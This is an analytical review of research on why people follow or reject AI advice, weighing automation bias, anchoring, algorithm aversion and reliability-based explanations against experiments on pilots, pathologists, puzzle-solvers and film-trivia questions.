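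Anchoring means starting an estimate from some number and adjusting too little. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, recounts Tversky and Kahneman's classic demonstration. They spun a seemingly random wheel, which they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of people and asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

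Anchoring pulls people towards whichever opinion comes first. If software displays a 70% risk of melanoma, a doctor may start at 70%, move down as she notices reassuring features, and stop too soon. The number affects her answer directly, whatever she thinks of the software's reliability, so anchoring acts on the action link. Romeo and Conti cite experiments in which people were more likely to agree with wrong AI advice if they saw it before making up their minds, and others in which people who answered first stuck to their own answers.

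Those results fit anchoring, but they could also arise because a doctor who has to answer first has to examine the mole first, and so may know more by the time the advice arrives. A cleaner test is to show users a number they know to be random. If random numbers did not move their estimates at all, anchoring would be a poor explanation of why the software's numbers do.

Deference to authority is harder to place because it can act on either the belief link or the action link. A doctor may take a hospital's endorsement of software as a mark of expertise and accept the software's advice without comparing it with her own judgement. If she infers from the endorsement that the software is accurate, deference acts on the belief link and may be quite reasonable. If she doubts the software but follows it because of who endorsed it, deference acts on the action link. Either way, it raises reliance.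 If an endorsement made no difference to people who had already seen the software's record, that would count against this kind of bias.

People may also comply for reasons that involve no bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable, yet preferred to use them because this made their decisions less risky for themselves. They also describe NarxCare, a prescribing system in the United States that can flag doctors who depart from its recommendations as "overprescribers", which may cost them their reputations or even their licences. Self-interest can explain why people in these cases rely on a tool more than their beliefs about its accuracy can explain. A researcher who looked only at their decisions might mistake this self-interest for deference to the tool.

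Urgency is supposed to make people fall back on the default. A doctor with a full waiting room has no time to compare the options, and changing the current one takes effort, so she leaves it in place. This bias acts on the action link, and its effect on reliance depends on the software's design. Urgency raises reliance if the software's recommendation is already ticked, but lowers it if the default is ordinary care and she must open a separate window to see the advice. It would count against the proposal if changing the default had no effect on what people did when they had little time.

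The table sets out the predictions. Automation bias has two rows because researchers disagree about its mechanism.

| Proposed bias | Where it acts | Effect on reliance | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias, as saved effort | Action link | Raises it | Easier checking doesn't make people follow fewer wrong suggestions |
| Automation bias, as overtrust | Belief link, then trust | Raises it | People who follow contradicted advice don't trust the system more than it deserves |
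| Algorithm aversion | Belief link | Lowers it | People lose confidence in a human adviser just as quickly after the same errors |
| Base-rate neglect | Belief link | For rare conditions, raises it for alarms and slightly lowers it for all-clears | Belief in an alarm falls as Bayes' rule requires when the condition becomes rarer |
| Confirmation bias | Belief link | Raises it for welcome advice, lowers it for unwelcome advice | Agreement with the user's opinion has no more effect than it should |
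| Overconfidence in one's own skill | Action link | Lowers it | People who accept their true scores reject advice just as often |
| Anchoring | Action link | Pulls towards whichever opinion comes first | Numbers known to be random don't move estimates |
| Deference to authority | Either link | Raises it for endorsed systems | Endorsement has no effect on people who know the system's record |
| Default under urgency | Action link | Depends on what the default is | Changing the default has no effect when time is short |

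### Two accounts of automation bias

The name "automation bias" comes from aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used it for errors caused by treating automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished *errors of commission*, in which someone follows a wrong suggestion, from *errors of omission*, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a simulated engine fire in which 75% of pilots with an automated checklist followed its advice and shut down the wrong engine, although cockpit instruments contradicted it, compared with 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist.

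Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if there was contrary evidence that the user could have recognised with the expertise her role demands and without unreasonable effort. If a pilot follows a wrong suggestion when no instrument contradicts it, she has made an error, but they would not call it automation bias.

Jovchevski and colleagues contrast two explanations. On the cognitive-heuristic account, people save effort by accepting the automated cue instead of looking for other evidence. On the overtrust account, people trust the system too much. Jovchevski and colleagues find the overtrust account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which treats both automation bias and complacency, a lapse in monitoring, as responses to overtrust. But that review also reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for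 attention, which fits the heuristic account at least as well.

Only the overtrust account explains reliance through trust. On that account, a system's reputation or past success leads users to trust it too much, and therefore to rely on it too much. Lowering their trust to the proper level should fix the problem. On the heuristic account, users over-rely on a system because they don't check its output, so they could judge the system accurately and still follow its mistakes. Making checks quicker should help them more than explaining the system's faults. The two causes can also work together, since users who trust a system more will probably check it less.

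In one of the experiments described in *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could err but said that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six others.

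Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Students without the aid missed only 0.18 of the same events. When asked afterwards, students with the aid estimated on average that about 82% of its directives had been correct, but the true figure was 94%. Since they underestimated the aid on average, overestimating it can't explain their errors. They also knew that the gauges were infallible, so anyone who compared a wrong directive with the gauge had clear grounds to reject it, and most of them probably didn't check.

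Skitka looked for further evidence using written scenarios in which participants didn't have to search for information. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. For each of 18 choices, the experimenters told them how often the computer and the gauges were correct. The students mostly chose the more reliable source, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Skitka concludes that people make errors of commission because they fail to check other evidence, rather than because they see it and discount it.

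The scenarios are weaker evidence for this than the flight simulation. The experimenters stated the reliability figures, which removed the effort of checking but also corrected any exaggerated belief in the computer. A person who normally overtrusts flight computers would have had no chance to show it. The scenarios do count against a general preference for computers among people who know how reliable they are, but some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, and these leanings cancelled out in the average.

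Both accounts may be right in different situations. Jovchevski and colleagues summarise related work in which a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted whether people complied with a computer when information contradicting it was in plain view. When people had to look for that information, attention and effort mattered far more.

Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias *weak* when users don't consult the contrary evidence and *strong* when they consider it and follow the system anyway. Their example of the weak form is an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In simple cases, wrong advice increased errors of commission by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students looked at less of the information that could have exposed the error. Their example of the strong form is a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in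 which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples by themselves and again with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted advice that contradicted their own assessment. Following it improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse.

Time pressure did not make these experts accept wrong advice more often, though their errors were larger when they did. If haste simply increased reliance, they would have accepted it more often.

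### When skipping the check is sensible

A check is worth making when

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals the error × harm avoided > cost of the check

Suppose the software is wrong on 5% of moles, and a doctor would catch half of those errors if she spent five more minutes on each mole. Over 100 moles, she would spend 500 minutes to catch 2.5 errors, or 200 minutes per error. She should probably spend that time if the errors are missed melanomas. If they are needless referrals that a colleague will correct next week, she may do more good by seeing other patients. In the second case, she will sometimes follow wrong advice that she could have caught, and an observer might well call this automation bias.

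Jovchevski and colleagues partly allow for this, because their definition excludes evidence that a user could consult only with unreasonable effort. Romeo and Conti likewise mention that overreliance may be a way to reduce mental load and need not come from misplaced trust. In Skitka's study, students with the aid gave about 89 correct responses out of 100 overall, compared with about 84 for students without it. Their habit of following the aid hurt their performance on a few events and helped it on the others.

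Collins makes a similar case about anchoring. Someone who wants to buy a four-bedroom house can sensibly start from the price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjust for the extra room. He cites an argument by Griffiths and colleagues that anchoring and adjustment can be *resource-rational*, meaning the best way to estimate something when we take the effort of thinking into account. Each further adjustment takes effort and improves the estimate by less, so it makes sense to stop while the estimate is still pulled somewhat towards the anchor.

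Collins applies this to a study by Rastogi and colleagues, who asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples consistent with that figure. In the main task of the first experiment, they reversed some of the AI's predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. Workers with 25 seconds per case disagreed with the reversed predictions more often than workers with less time, and the researchers took this as evidence that more time reduces anchoring bias.

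Collins objects that the workers had good reason to trust the AI, since the experimenters had told them to expect 85% accuracy and then demonstrated it. He would call the AI's prediction information rather than an anchor. In a second experiment, every change to the procedure that made people follow fewer wrong predictions also made them follow fewer right ones. Their overall performance hardly changed, and they got no better at telling good advice from bad. Collins suspects that with an AI as accurate as advertised, the usual problem would be relying on it too little.

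His objection is persuasive for this study, because an unbiased worker who believed what the experimenters said would have behaved in much the same way. The effect of having more time to disagree also fits the resource-rational view, since people who can think for longer should adjust further.

The effort of checking can't justify every error, however. If people skip checks because they aren't worth the effort, they should put the effort they save into something else, or at least feel less burdened. But Skitka's students who had the aid did no better at the joystick task than those without it, and they reported trying just as hard. An efficient user should also check more when errors matter more, yet making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in the study by Mosier and colleagues. These null results are weak evidence, but they are not what one would expect from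 people who were carefully rationing their effort.

The argument also doesn't cover people who have already done the checking. A pathologist who has made her own estimate saves no effort by discarding it. She may still have a good reason to defer if she knows that the AI is usually better than she is. Jovchevski and colleagues reply to this objection that whether trust is well calibrated depends on the system's actual performance, regardless of how confident users are in themselves. They would diagnose overtrust partly by whether the resulting decisions are correct. But a reasonable decision can turn out badly, so the 38 spoiled estimates don't by themselves show a bias. If deferring had been a sound policy, it should have helped more often than it hurt. It helped 29 times and hurt 38 times, which is discouraging, but the split is so close to even that it could easily be chance.

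Their example of a loan officer is more convincing. He thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but he isn't confident. An AI rates her as high-risk. He knows its training data contained too few people with incomes like hers, but he defers to it anyway because it has generally been right. His low confidence doesn't justify this, because he ignores a specific reason to doubt the AI in this case. Strong automation bias is clearest in cases like this one, where the user already has evidence that, by their own standards, should have changed their mind.

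The resource-rational argument also does little to explain why people respond to cues that contain no information. Saving effort could explain why a doctor stays close to a number from accurate software, but it explains much less well why people stay close to a random number from a wheel, or why they believe a low score more readily when it belongs to a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name.

### Opposite biases in one list

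Several of these biases predict opposite behavior. A researcher can cite automation bias when doctors follow wrong advice and algorithm aversion when they reject correct advice. Confirmation bias and anchoring can explain either result, depending on what the doctor thought or saw first. A researcher who can choose from the whole list after the experiment will find a bias that fits any result. But a result doesn't support a theory that could have explained the opposite result equally well.

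Three of the studies Romeo and Conti review, including Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's, found no general automation bias, but did find that people accepted advice that matched their prior judgements. Romeo and Conti reply in part that one of these studies tested mental health practitioners, whose profession tends to be more averse to AI. That may be true, but if aversion can cancel automation bias whenever automation bias fails to appear, no experiment could provide evidence against either bias.

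The remedy is to specify beforehand when each bias should occur. Klingbeil and colleagues found that people followed advice labelled as coming from an AI even against their own assessment, and proposed that people rely on whichever adviser they consider better suited to the task. This predicts that people should rely on AI for calculation and on other people for social, emotional or ethical questions. But Romeo and Conti point out that the proposal doesn't fully account for reliance on AI in financial decisions that involve both kinds of judgement, or for studies in which people both overrelied and underrelied on AI in the same task.

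Romeo and Conti suggest instead that aversion and overreliance depend on a combination of expertise in the subject and familiarity with AI. Combined with the pattern in Horowitz and Kahn's study, this implies that a short course on AI could turn people who avoid its advice into people who follow it too readily, and that further teaching would correct this. If the short course left them as averse as before, or immediately made them better judges of the advice, that would count against the proposal.

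The reliability account must also make predictions that could turn out wrong. Unless researchers have recorded users' beliefs beforehand, its defenders can explain any decision by supposing that the user thought the software was better or worse than it was.

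## Experiments that change how accurate the AI's advice is

If reliability explains reliance, people should follow a system's advice more often when researchers make it more accurate. Some researchers test this by giving one group a more accurate system and another group a less accurate one, then comparing how often each group follows the advice. Others give everyone the same system, make it wrong on some questions, and see whether people follow its wrong answers as often as its right ones.

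### Better and worse systems

Elder et al. (2022), in *Knowing When to Pass*, had people bet on a series of basketball games and paid them according to their results. For each game, participants chose either to bet that their team would win or to pass. Some got advice from a highly reliable AI, some from a less reliable one, and some got none. With the highly reliable AI, participants were more accurate and better at telling winning games from losing ones. They were also more likely to follow advice to pass, as the reliability account predicts, but no more likely to follow advice to bet.

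The pay scheme may explain the difference. It encouraged risk-taking, so participants may have wanted to bet on most games anyway. Advice to bet would then have changed few decisions.

Elder et al. also found that people undervalued the advice. They compared participants' behaviour with a model of *probability matching*, in which people follow advice about as often as it is right. This is a poor strategy if people have no other information. Someone who follows 80%-accurate advice on a random 80% of yes-or-no questions, and does the opposite on the rest, will be right 68% of the time, compared with 80% if they always follow it. Participants' behaviour fitted this model only when the less reliable AI advised them to bet. So better advice increased reliance, but only for one kind of recommendation, and people still benefited less from it than they could have.

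Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, found reliance much closer to the ideal. They used noise to distort photographs of everyday things such as bears, bicycles and clocks, and asked 132 people to choose the right label from 16. Each participant saw 256 images, 192 with advice from an AI and 64 without. The researchers trained three versions of the AI for different lengths of time, so that one was worse than people, one about as good and one better, and gave each version to 44 participants. The screen showed how confident the AI was in each label and, after every image, the right answer.

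All three versions of the AI made participants more accurate, and the better versions helped more. Even the version that was less accurate than its users helped, which it could do only if they followed it mainly on images where it was more likely than they were to be right. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues compared the results with an upper limit that counts an image as correct if either the person or the AI would have classified it correctly. Participants came close to this limit, although nobody could be sure of reaching it without knowing who was right each time.

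Tejeda Lemus and colleagues conclude that their participants did not show automation bias. But they define the bias as always choosing the AI's answer, so their test would miss someone who followed wrong advice too often but not always. The participants' closeness to the upper limit is more convincing evidence, because frequent overreliance would have lowered their accuracy.

They also suggest why people did so well. Almost everyone is an expert at recognising everyday objects and knows how good they are at it. Participants had to rate their confidence in each answer, which may have made them stop and think. The feedback also let them learn when the AI was right. Doctors who use diagnostic software often lack such feedback.

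Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, also suggest that performance matters. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) cites one by Hancock and colleagues in which a robot's characteristics and performance had the strongest influence on trust. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites another, by Kaplan and colleagues, in which factors related to the human user had only small effects on trust in AI. Both results favour the reliability account over one based on personal traits.

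However, a robot's characteristics include its personality and human-like features as well as its reliability, so Hancock's ranking doesn't separate how well a robot works from how it looks. Such rankings also depend on what the original researchers chose to compare. If they compared a nearly perfect robot with a very unreliable one, but the users they compared differed only slightly in personality, the robot's performance would seem to matter more than the users' personalities even if both were equally important.

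A more recent meta-analysis, *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026), pooled 40 studies and found that people's expectations of AI's performance affected their acceptance of it indirectly, through trust and attitudes. This evidence concerns perceived performance and the intention to use AI, so it doesn't show whether people's behaviour depends on a system's actual accuracy.

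### Right and wrong answers from the same system

People who follow an AI will do worse when it is wrong, even if they have good reason to follow it, so a drop in performance in those cases doesn't by itself show overreliance. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that performance in its face-matching experiments fell steeply whenever the AI's prediction was inaccurate, and takes this as a sign of substantial overreliance. Comparing how people treat the AI's right and wrong answers is more informative.

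In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied the accuracy of an AI's advice in three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. They used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

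Participants with AI could consult GPT-4o about each puzzle as much as they liked, or ignore it. Hidden prompts made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with AI solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which is 25 points higher and 14 points lower than without AI (the paper's abstract gives the second difference as 15). They consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with AI were also more confident in their answers (77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it), and those who received more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

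Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They grant that surrender is not always irrational, since people may do well to defer to a system that is better than they are.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give by themselves, so some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but presumably affected only the 52.8% on which participants consulted the chatbot. If so, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). Wrong advice therefore caused errors on roughly a quarter of the puzzles people asked about, which is still a lot but far less than 79.8%.

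The table shows the results of all three experiments. Accuracy with AI is the average over puzzles with right and wrong advice, including puzzles on which people didn't consult the chatbot.

| Group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% | 51.9% |
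| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Experiment 3, no incentives or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Experiment 3, incentives and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% | 63.3% |

The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people in the first four groups did slightly better with it than without it. The decision rule predicts this, because someone who solves fewer than half of the puzzles alone loses nothing, on average, by copying a source that is right on half of them. People in the last group solved 64.2% by themselves, so copying would have lowered their average score, and they rejected wrong advice about twice as often as the comparison group did.

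That doesn't fully excuse the people who followed wrong answers. They could have checked most of those answers with a little arithmetic, so they had easy access to contrary evidence, which Jovchevski and colleagues require before calling an error automation bias. But in the first two experiments, participants weren't paid for accuracy, and some may have decided that checking wasn't worth the effort.

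### Time pressure, rewards and personal traits

In the second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for people without a time limit, and followed its wrong answers about as often. They seem to have followed right answers less often than wrong ones, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that time pressure changed how selective people were. The time limit did make people worse at the puzzles, with or without AI.

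In Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of the three experiments, time pressure raised the odds of following the AI's wrong answer relative to overriding it and solving the puzzle. Successful overrides fell by about 12 percentage points, but cases where people rejected the AI's wrong answer and gave a different wrong answer rose by about 8. So most of the change came from people who still resisted the advice but no longer had time to find the right answer.

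In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They followed 57.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 80.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed the chatbot's correct advice slightly more often than the other group did, so a general loss of trust in it can't explain the difference. They probably solved more of the puzzles themselves and so could see which advice was wrong.

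This result fits the view that people check advice when it is worth their while. It contrasts with the earlier study of pilots, in which accountability had no significant effect on automation bias. But because Shaw and Nave introduced the financial rewards and the feedback together, we can't tell how much each contributed. The feedback could have taught people that the chatbot was unreliable, in which case the reliability account explains the change, whereas the rewards could only have given them a reason to try harder.

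Shaw and Nave also measured personal traits. People who said they trusted AI more showed a larger gap between their accuracy when the chatbot's advice was right and their accuracy when it was wrong. The gap was smaller among people with higher fluid intelligence and among those with a higher *need for cognition*, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. This seems to support the psychological account, because the chatbot was equally reliable for everyone.

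But trust in AI may largely be a belief that AI is usually right, and people who are good at puzzles have less reason to take advice. Participants also answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have influenced their answers. Need for cognition is the best candidate for an effect unrelated to reliability, since enjoying hard thinking is not a belief about how accurate a chatbot is. Its effect was modest, however. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition asked for advice less often, but there was no clear evidence that they were less likely to follow it once they had asked.

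### A chatbot that was nearly always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), another preprint, studied whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Online text seldom mentions such details, so language models often make up an answer. The researchers chose Step 3.5 Flash, a model that almost always got these questions wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

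In the first experiment (1a in the table), participants with AI could send each question to the live model. About 10% of requests failed, so in the later experiments the researchers showed stored answers from the same model, three for each question, chosen at random. From experiment 2 on, some participants won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

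| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

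People with AI almost stopped saying "I don't know", and they were right much less often. Without stakes, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it, averaged over the three experiments that measured this. But people were more confident with AI. In experiment 2, confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100 without stakes, and from 37.7 to 73.5 with stakes.

When nothing was at stake, the answers people gave with AI look much like copies of the AI's. Two of the AI's 18 stored answers, "white" for the uniform (with dark blue trim) and "green" for the turtle in *Momo*, fit the paper's list of acceptable answers. A participant who copied every answer could therefore have scored about 11%, close to the 7% to 11% that people actually scored.

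Having money at stake helped participants a little. They requested advice on fewer questions (4.93 out of six instead of 5.44 in experiment 2, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in experiment 3) and got more answers right. In all three experiments, stakes raised the rate of declining modestly, if at all, and by similar amounts with and without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a larger increase without AI.

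These mistakes were expensive relative to the stakes. In experiment 2, participants who had AI advice and money at stake lost an average of about 6 cents per question, while those without AI advice lost about 1 cent.

### What a reasonable user would have done

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used an AI that was usually wrong. Following good advice makes sense, and people who get it may stop saying "I don't know" simply because they know more than before. Since the advice in this study was mostly bad, they argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers "cannot be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool".

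The tool was unreliable on these questions, but participants could tell only if they already knew the answers. They never saw the model's name, and Marcoccia and colleagues don't mention giving feedback after each answer. People can act only on how reliable they think an AI is, and someone who reasonably expects it to be right will follow wrong advice without being biased. The experiments therefore rule out the explanation that people sensibly relied on a reliable tool, but participants may still have had good reason to think it was reliable.

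Participants could well have had good reason to expect accurate advice. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the six questions to newer models in July 2026, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right by the paper's list of acceptable answers, missing only the question about Monica's vehicle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did less well. A participant used to one of the better models might have expected the chatbot in the experiment to be right about 80% of the time.

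We can work out how such a person should respond to the AI's mistakes. Suppose that her earlier experience of chatbots is worth ten cases, eight successes and two failures, so that she gives the next answer an 80% chance of being right. In the simplest Bayesian model, she adds each new case to her tally and takes the share of successes as her new estimate. After *n* failures in a row, her estimate is

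8 / (10 + *n*)

which is 73% after one failure, 62% after three and 50% after six.

Without AI, participants got about 28% of the questions right, so she should prefer the AI's answer to a typical guess of her own even after six failures. She could also decline to answer, but with 10 cents to win or lose, she should expect to gain by answering if she thinks the answer is more likely right than wrong. After five failures, she still puts the chance that the AI's next answer is right at 8/15, or 53%. She should therefore give the AI's answer to all six questions, even if the experimenters told her each time that the last one was wrong. Participants in the actual experiments got no such feedback, so her estimate would have stayed at 80%.

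These figures depend on how much experience her 80% estimate is based on. If it were based on five cases (four successes and one failure), three failures would lower it to 50%. If it were based on a hundred, it would still be 75% after six failures. She should also change her mind faster if she thinks the AI's success on other tasks is weak evidence of how well it answers film trivia. To judge whether a participant followed the AI for too long, researchers would have to know how accurate she expected it to be at the start and how sure she was.

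The confidence ratings in experiment 2 are about what we would expect if people copied most of the AI's answers and thought it was right three times out of four. If we read the ratings as probabilities, people who had the AI and faced stakes were usually right to answer rather than decline, given what they believed. Their mistake would then be in the belief link. We can't tell from the ratings whether that belief was reasonable or whether, as Marcoccia and colleagues suggest, fluent answers made people feel they knew more than they did.

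Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people with AI gave fewer correct answers even though they answered more questions, and infer that these people abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out. Some probably did. But several questions were easy to guess. "A car" counted as a correct answer to the question about Monica's vehicle, and green, brown or blue to the one about the turtle's color. Someone with a vague hunch that the turtle was green would have been sensible to accept a different answer from an AI she thought was right 80% of the time.

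The effect of money is harder to reconcile with reasonable trust. People who think the AI is much better than they are have more reason to consult it when money depends on the answer, yet participants consulted it less. Perhaps some had never thought the AI was that good and used it because it was easier than searching their memory. Others may have suspected a trick once the researchers said they would fine them for mistakes. Some may have looked up the answers elsewhere, which Marcoccia and colleagues did not record. Looking up answers seems unlikely to be the main reason, because in experiments 3 and 4 the stakes did not make people without AI any more accurate. So some of the reliance in these experiments probably came from convenience, even if most of it came from a reasonable expectation that the AI would be right.

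If people keep following an AI after repeatedly seeing it fail, that is much stronger evidence of bias. Among these studies of wrong advice, only Shaw and Nave's third experiment gave participants feedback on whether their answers were right, and only in the group that also received rewards. Shaw and Nave argue that if people's deference depended mainly on how accurate they thought the AI was, feedback should have weakened it. It did, but the group still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

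Participants got too little feedback, though, to show whether people ignore an AI's record. They saw only six puzzles with AI, and the AI was wrong on about three of them. Someone who consulted it on half of the puzzles would have seen it fail once or twice. If she had started from eight successes and two failures, one more success and two more failures would have lowered her estimate of its accuracy only to 9/13, or 69%, still above the 64.2% this group achieved without AI. Her best way to catch a wrong answer was to check the arithmetic.

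The noisy-image study gave people far more chances to learn, with 192 rounds of feedback on images with AI advice, and their reliance was close to the best possible. This fits the reliability account, but participants also saw how confident the AI was and had a lifetime's practice at the task. To show how much of their success came from seeing the AI's record, an experiment would have to vary the amount of feedback on a single task.

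## Experiments that keep accuracy fixed and change something else

Researchers can also give two groups equally accurate advice and change something else, such as the advice's stated source. If one group follows the advice more often, the system's actual reliability can't explain the difference, but the groups' beliefs about its reliability still can. For example, a doctor who accepts advice more readily because she thinks a specialist wrote it probably believes that specialists give more reliable advice.

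To interpret these experiments, we need to know how accurate participants thought the advice was. If they thought it was equally accurate in both conditions but followed it more in one, something changed at the action link. If they thought it was more accurate in one condition, at least part of the change may have been at the belief link, and we then have to ask whether they had good reason to think so.

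### Advice from people and advice from algorithms

Two early findings seem to conflict. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people stake a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) summarizes this as people losing confidence faster in algorithms than in humans after equivalent failures. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to estimate quantities, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and to revise their estimates after seeing advice. People moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

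The findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. People may expect a great deal of algorithms and be disappointed when they see one fail. Some of that disappointment could be reasonable, since an error is more surprising from a source you expected to be nearly perfect. But choosing the person after seeing the model do better is hard to defend.

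In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of labelling advice as human or AI in four tasks with 436 people. Participants answered each question on a sliding scale, saw advice marked with a small icon of a person or a computer, and answered again. The advice was the same under both labels and was based on the average answer of about 50 earlier participants. The researchers told everyone it was 80% accurate and gave no feedback.

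| Task | Changed their answer, "human" advice | Changed their answer, "AI" advice | Accuracy gained, "human" advice | Accuracy gained, "AI" advice | Who participants thought was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating paintings | 46.0% | 52.3% | 7.1 points | 11.8 points | AI |
| Recognising cities | 48.2% | 54.5% | 3.7 points | 6.2 points | AI |
| Spotting sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points | People |
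| Guessing incomes | 41.8% | 47.5% | 2.4 points | 3.5 points | AI |

The label affected whether people changed their answers, but those who did change them moved about equally far under either label. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked participants whether an AI or the average person would do better at the task. On all four tasks, the label's effect favored the kind of adviser that participants generally thought was better. In their statistical analysis, people were more likely to change their answers if they thought the kind of adviser they were told they had was better at the task, and the label had no consistent effect beyond that. So the label seems to have worked mainly through these beliefs. Most participants answered the question about beliefs after the task, but a smaller group who answered it both before and after showed no systematic change in their beliefs.

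Participants who fully accepted the 80% figure had no good reason to treat the advice differently because of its label. But the figure was only a claim, and someone convinced that computers can't detect sarcasm might reasonably doubt it. When Vodrahalli and colleagues told other groups that the advice on paintings was 65% or 95% accurate, people who thought their kind of adviser was better were no more likely than others to change their answers. The belief's influence may therefore be less stable than the main experiments suggest.

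In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies, Qin and colleagues (2025) conclude that people prefer AI to humans only if they think the AI is more capable at the task and don't think the decision needs to be tailored to the individual. If either condition fails, they prefer a human.

The first condition is close to perceived reliability. The second might be too, because a patient who thinks software treats everyone as average may expect it to be wrong about her in particular. But she might also want someone to consider her as an individual even if this made the diagnosis no more accurate, and the reliability account leaves out that preference.

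### How the advice looks

An AI often gives no sign of how sure it is, so people guess from its behaviour. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), people watched another agent decide which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated the agent's confidence from 0 to 100. The agent was supposedly either a person or a robot, but the same formulas generated the behaviour of both. In the first experiment, 113 participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. The gap narrowed as they watched, as we would expect if they began with a high opinion of robots and learned from what they saw.

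Participants also took fast answers as a sign of confidence, slightly more so for the robot. Speed was a reasonable cue in this experiment because Colombatto and Fleming based the response times on those of real people, which could vary with the difficulty of the image and whether the answer was right. But software may take the same time on easy and hard questions. In the second experiment, both agents always answered in about a quarter of a second, and the average ratings rose to 64 for the robot and 52 for the person. Perhaps speed impressed people even when it didn't vary with difficulty or accuracy, though the agents' accuracy also came from a different source in that experiment.

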